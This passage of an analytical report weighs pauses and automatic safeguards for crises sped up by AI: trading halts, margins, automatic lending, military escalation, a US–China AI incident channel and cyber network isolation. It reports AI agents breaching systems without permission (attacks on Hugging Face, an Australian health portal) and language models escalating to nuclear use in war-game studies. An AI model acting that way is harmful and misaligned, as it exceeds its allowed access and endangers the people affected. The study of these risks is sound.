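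The harm from a false trip depends on where the fault is. If 30 firms use a model and three of them have given it bad instructions, halting the model stops the other 27 unnecessarily. If the provider has released a faulty update, stopping all 30 is right, but returning them to the previous version would be better. Providers could reduce the risk from faulty updates without any halt by updating a few firms at a time, much as grid engineers avoid giving every plant the same disconnection limit.

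A stopped agent is not necessarily in a safe state. It may hold shares bought with borrowed money, or have taken only one of two positions meant to offset each other. Its firm therefore needs staff or a second system able to take over. If most firms choose the same second system, herding will continue through that system.

### Who is left to buy

Halting many traders at once may remove more buyers than sellers. In the table, which uses invented figures, AI agents account for 60 per cent of the selling in one case and 20 per cent in the other, but the market looks the same from outside in both cases before the halt.

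| Situation | Sell orders | Buy orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | £100m | £70m | £30m more selling |
| Agents stopped, after placing £60m of the selling and £20m of the buying | £40m | £50m | £10m more buying |
| Agents stopped, after placing £20m of the selling and £50m of the buying | £80m | £20m | £60m more selling |

A halt that applies only to AI agents removes the cause of a price fall if the agents' selling is driving it. If people are panicking and agents are buying from them, the halt worsens the shortage of buyers. Something similar happened in May 2010, when trading firms' own automatic stops took them out of the market just as sellers needed them. A designer could block only the agents' sell orders, but an agent that buys in order to resell will soon stop buying if it can't sell.

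An ordinary single-stock pause avoids this problem because it stops everybody and then brings buyers and sellers together in an auction. It still looks like the better tool for a sudden fall with an unknown cause. Halting one model makes more sense once there is good evidence that the model is faulty. This would work best while the rest of the market was already paused, so that the model's orders could be left out of the reopening auction. That leaves perhaps five or 15 minutes to identify the model, which is not realistic unless orders carry identifying codes.

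### The conventional advice

In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised authorities to revise circuit breakers and margin requirements (the money traders must deposit to cover possible losses) for markets with more AI trading. It gave this advice because it thought AI could make markets faster and more volatile under stress.

A sudden rise in margins can force funds to sell. A fund with £100 million of futures and a 5 per cent margin has deposited £5 million. If turmoil leads the clearing house to double the rate, the fund must find another £5 million immediately, on top of any losses. Had the rate been 8 per cent all along, it would need only £2 million more. The higher rate ties up more money when markets are calm, but fewer funds have to sell during turmoil. Unlike a halt, it also works without anyone telling agents and people apart.

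The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has concentrated on individual firms. In June 2026 it consulted on sound practices for adopting AI, and by November it had a set of 12, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter. Better testing should prevent some faults, but all 100 funds in the herding example could follow all 12 practices and still sell at the same time, because no single fund has done anything wrong.

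### Support that starts automatically

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that a pause for deliberation may come too late if AI shortens a financial crisis to minutes. They propose that authorities would need to set up financial support that starts automatically and have AI systems of their own.

The first part of this seems too pessimistic for stock exchanges, where a halt takes effect within a second or so of its trigger. The argument is much stronger for the rest of the financial system. A halt in share trading doesn't stop depositors from moving their savings, lenders from refusing to renew loans or clearing houses from asking for more margin. The Financial Policy Committee also worries that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

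The Bank already has a tool that could provide such support, but people have to activate it. Breeden (2026), in *This time is different?*, describes a facility for severe disruption in the market for gilts (UK government bonds). The facility lends cash to insurers, pension funds and some related funds, which hand over gilts as security.

If 20 pension funds must each find £200 million by the afternoon and all sell gilts, their £4 billion of sales push the price down, which may lead to further demands for cash. A halt postpones the sales, but the money is still due that afternoon. If the funds can borrow against their gilts, they can raise the cash without selling.

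Automatic lending would need a trigger, an interest rate, an upper limit and an end date. A false trigger could do little harm if the loans cost more than ordinary borrowing, because hardly anyone would take them on a calm day. The greater danger is that funds would borrow more beforehand because they count on a rescue, and that an agent would learn to push prices towards the trigger because support will follow. Breeden says the Bank can offer its present facility precisely because the funds that use it are already resilient. Automatic lending would depend even more on resilience requirements, since nobody would examine the borrowers on the day.

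Loans can help sound firms that are short of cash, but they would not stop a faulty machine, which calls for a pause. Knight Capital's servers would have gone on sending orders for as long as the firm had money, so lending to it would have increased the loss. In the first minutes of a crisis, an authority may not know which problem it faces, so it probably needs both pauses and loans.

Authorities would use their own AI for this. According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA has a "market first responder" agent that draws on a billion rows of data a day to supervise about 9,000 smaller firms that report their trades. It is meant to catch market abuse sooner, not to manage a crisis. Breeden has suggested that central banks could use a "digital twin", a working model of the financial system fed with data, to simulate how trouble might spread.

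A supervisor's AI could distinguish an error from a cash shortage faster than a committee can, but if it runs on the same model as the traders' agents, it may make the same mistake at the same time. The supervisor's AI would also be deciding how to use public money. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal would move most of the human decisions to before the crisis, when officials have months to choose the trigger and the terms. A sensible compromise would be to make the first loans automatically, up to a fixed total, and require a person to approve anything beyond it.

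## Crises in which nobody can halt every side: military escalation and cyber attacks

A stock exchange can stop everyone who trades on it, and after the 2010 flash crash regulators could make single-stock pauses apply on every trading venue. A reactor's operator can shut down the whole reactor. But rival states have no regulator above them that could halt both their armed forces, and nobody can halt both a company and the criminals breaking into its network. Either both sides agree to pause, or one side stops alone and may be worse off for it.

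### Why neither side wants to stop first

Suppose two states in a crisis, A and B, have automated forces on high alert, and each can pause its own or let them continue. The payoffs below are invented. In each pair, A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do better if both pause than if both continue. But A gains by continuing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

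Verification changes the payoffs. Suppose that when one state breaks the pause, the other has a probability q of noticing before the first gains any advantage. The other state then resumes too, and both get 1. Breaking the pause now yields an average of 4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, or 4 − 3q. This is less than the 3 from pausing if q exceeds one third, so a state that expects its rival to pause does best to pause as well.

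A state will still continue if it expects its rival to continue. If q is one half, pausing alone is worth only 0.5 on average, and each state will pause only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to pause. Verification makes a joint pause possible, but the two governments still have to talk to arrange one.

Software is much harder for inspectors to check than missile silos, which they can count, because a state could switch off an autonomous mode for the inspection and switch it back on afterwards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and that arms control agreements would therefore be unenforceable if states relied on such models. That may be too pessimistic, because an agreement could cover what a model is connected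 to, such as whether it can fire a weapon without a person, which should be easier to check than what it would decide.

### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war", named after the flash crash. One side's automated system misclassifies a patrol as an attack and fires. The other side's system detects the shot and fires back, which the first system registers as confirmation of an attack. Both systems follow their rules correctly, yet they start a battle that no commander ordered. If each exchange of fire took two seconds and the commanders needed five minutes to understand what was happening, 150 exchanges would take place before anyone made a decision. Scharre points out that war, unlike a market, has no referee who can call a time-out.

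Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises a related argument about nuclear weapons by James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy. Johnson argues that deterrence depends on careful signals between governments, and that shorter decision times and machine reasoning that people can't follow could make those signals harder to send and read.

The evidence for a flash war is thin because there hasn't been one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three people, after misidentifying both aircraft as missiles. These incidents show that a fast weapon can fire on a false reading, but neither set off a chain of retaliation. In a war game that the research organisation RAND published in 2020, the speed of automated forces led to escalation that the human players had not intended, though one game is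 closer to an illustration than a test.

The main counter-argument is that armed forces also fear weapons that could start a war without orders. Since 2012, American policy has required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Armies in peacetime also mostly lack the reason trading firms had to compete over milliseconds every day.

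This seems persuasive for a decision to attack but weaker for defence. An incoming missile may leave a ship's crew only seconds, so some naval defences already have an automatic firing mode. A state that thinks its rival reacts faster has a reason to use such modes more widely. It might even give up control on purpose. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system can be more believable because people have less power to call it off.

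Armed forces are also acquiring more of these systems. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the US Secretary of War announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, while two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment and skills had not passed. A new command doesn't remove people from decisions, but each person may have to supervise more machines and could fall behind in a crisis, as Waymo's remote staff did.

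### War games played by language models

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, make decisions for invented nations. Another model worked out the consequences of each action, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five showed some initial escalation, and in rare cases most took violent or nuclear action. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. All those models are long out of date, so the later experiments matter more.

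Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. In each turn, both players chose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. Each announced an intention and then picked an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 options ran from surrender to full nuclear war, and the models received only descriptions of them, without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player was told it was an accident.

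At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme actions. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only about a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole cause of the difference. The end of a game is also artificial, since a player on the last turn faces no later consequences, while a real government does. Still, the result is a warning about pauses of fixed length, because a ceasefire with a set end gives a deadline to any side that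 expects to be worse off afterwards.

Jensen and colleagues ran a much simpler test on a much larger scale. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers created versions with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times by choosing from a fixed list, which produced about 380,000 answers.

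The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers about escalation, but actual use always stayed below 2 per cent. The average was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies. The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants advice in a crisis. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and in 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

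Nuclear use occurred in under 2 per cent of answers but in 95 per cent of games, and a good part of that gap arises because each game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and the design, because Payne's players were trying to win and reacted to each other's moves.

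Neither study can show what a real command would do with AI. Payne notes that nobody is proposing to let a language model decide on nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't tell whether experts would have been steadier or more restrained. Their fixed list also left out common government actions, such as asking for more information or consulting allies. In a small check that let models reject the list, 14 of 24 answers about arms control did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Restraint may therefore be more common than the main results suggest.

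The instability is the most useful finding, because a model may draft the assessment that a general reads even if a person makes the decision. If its recommendation might change on another run, the staff need to run the model several times and show the general how often the answers differed.

### Hotlines, delays and limits

A hotline makes a joint pause quicker to arrange, though it stops nothing by itself. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. Such a link would have helped the players in Payne's games, who could not easily prove that an escalation was an accident. But a state that had attacked on purpose could send the same message as one that had made a mistake. A hotline also works only if the other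 side answers. According to the Pentagon, China declined a call between the two countries' defence ministers in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Built-in delays do more, because they don't depend on anyone's good intentions during the crisis. Some advocates of arms control want states to store nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, so that a launch would take hours or days to prepare and leaders would have time to check a warning. Critics object that a crisis could start a race to reassemble the missiles, because the state that began first would gain an advantage. This resembles the magnet effect near a trading halt. The race is less dangerous if each side also has submarines that would survive a first strike, because each can then wait without losing its ability to retaliate.

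A delay also has to be visible to the other side. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check this, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes, so the agreement added almost no time for a decision.

Limits on automated responses are easier to adopt because a state can impose them on itself. It could let its defences shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require a person to approve any strike on the launch site. If a sensor makes a mistake, no retaliation begins until a person has checked the warning. In the payoff table, a state that pauses alone does badly because it is left exposed. This limit avoids most of that exposure because the state keeps its automated defences.

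In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. But how much protection a human decision provides depends on the time and information the person has. An officer who has three minutes and a summary written by a model may approve whatever the model recommends, as users of coding agents do when they get too many approval requests.

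The United States and China may have extended this promise beyond nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi had called for AI to stay under human control. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. They still have to settle which actions count as major and how much a person must do, because the agreement will change very little if one click on an approval button is enough.

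### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents after a summit in Washington in September 2026. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for it. The two governments also set up a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side must share.

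The channel therefore has no trigger yet. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier and far more frequent warnings than Chan's, which would produce few false alarms but might delay the first message until after the damage.

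Triolo also thinks that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. This step looks the most likely to fail, because a government can pass on only what it knows. After Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI took four days to discover that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have spent those days assuming that Washington had ordered the attack. Agents have already got into a government's systems by accident. VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

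Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met there on 19 November, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. At the same summit, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. An early test of the incident channel would be more informative than another statement of principle, because it would show who answers and how long they take to answer a technical question.

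### Isolating a network

No such channel can reach a criminal gang. A company under attack can disconnect its own systems, but this disrupts its own work without stopping the attackers, who keep whatever they have already copied and can try somebody else.

Two British retailers, Marks and Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op, came under attack within days of each other in April 2025. In both cases the attackers used social engineering, tricking people into giving them access. At M&S they then deployed ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment to unlock them. People who told the BBC that they were the attackers said the Co-op disconnected parts of its network before they could deploy ransomware there. The costs in the table are the companies' own figures.

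| | M&S | Co-op |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Encrypted some of its servers | None deployed |
| Stolen data | Customers' personal details | Details of all 6.5 million members |
| Disruption | No online orders for 46 days, and no click and collect until August | Gaps on shelves, with supplier ordering recovering from mid-May |
| Cost | About £300 million of operating profit, before insurance and savings | £206 million of sales and £80 million of profit in the first half of the year |

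The Co-op seems to have recovered faster because it disconnected early, but two companies are too few to be sure. M&S depended more on online sales, and the attackers may have got further into its systems. The case does show that even a timely disconnection can be expensive. The Co-op's came too late to protect its members' data, and the shutdown was not entirely safe, because the Co-op is the main grocer in some remote places and had to send supplies to those shops first. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyber attacks, estimated the total cost of the two attacks at between £270 million and £440 million, including losses to suppliers and other businesses.

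### When attackers need hours instead of weeks

Many other attacks start from a software flaw that the maker has already announced and fixed. Customers then have to install the fix before attackers work out how to use the flaw. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time from a fix to the first known attack fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. AI agents probably had little to do with that fall, but they can speed up attackers' work. In 2024 Fang and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 13 of them, compared with only one when it didn't have the descriptions.

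Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and can safely update 100 a day (invented figures):

| First attack after the announcement | Machines still unprotected |
|---|---|
| 32 days | None |
| Five days | 500 |
| One day | 900 |
| Two hours | Nearly all |

Working faster helps, and defenders can also use AI to find flaws and test fixes. But a hospital can't restart every machine within two hours after a flaw is announced. It has to isolate the vulnerable machines first and update them later, so it might isolate machines every month instead of only in emergencies.

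People can be too slow to isolate part of a network during a cyber attack. If an attacker needs 20 minutes to move from one machine to the rest and the security team needs an hour to meet, the network has to disconnect the affected part automatically. However, an attacker who knows what triggers the disconnection can set it off deliberately to shut the company down. Dividing the network into sections limits the damage from a false trip. A suspicious login in the accounts office, for example, would disconnect only that office and leave the tills and the pharmacy running.

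Automatic responses should be limited to the defender's own network. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a system that struck back automatically might damage an innocent company or, during a crisis, a foreign government's network. That government would then have to decide whether the strike was deliberate, possibly while its own automated defences were already responding.
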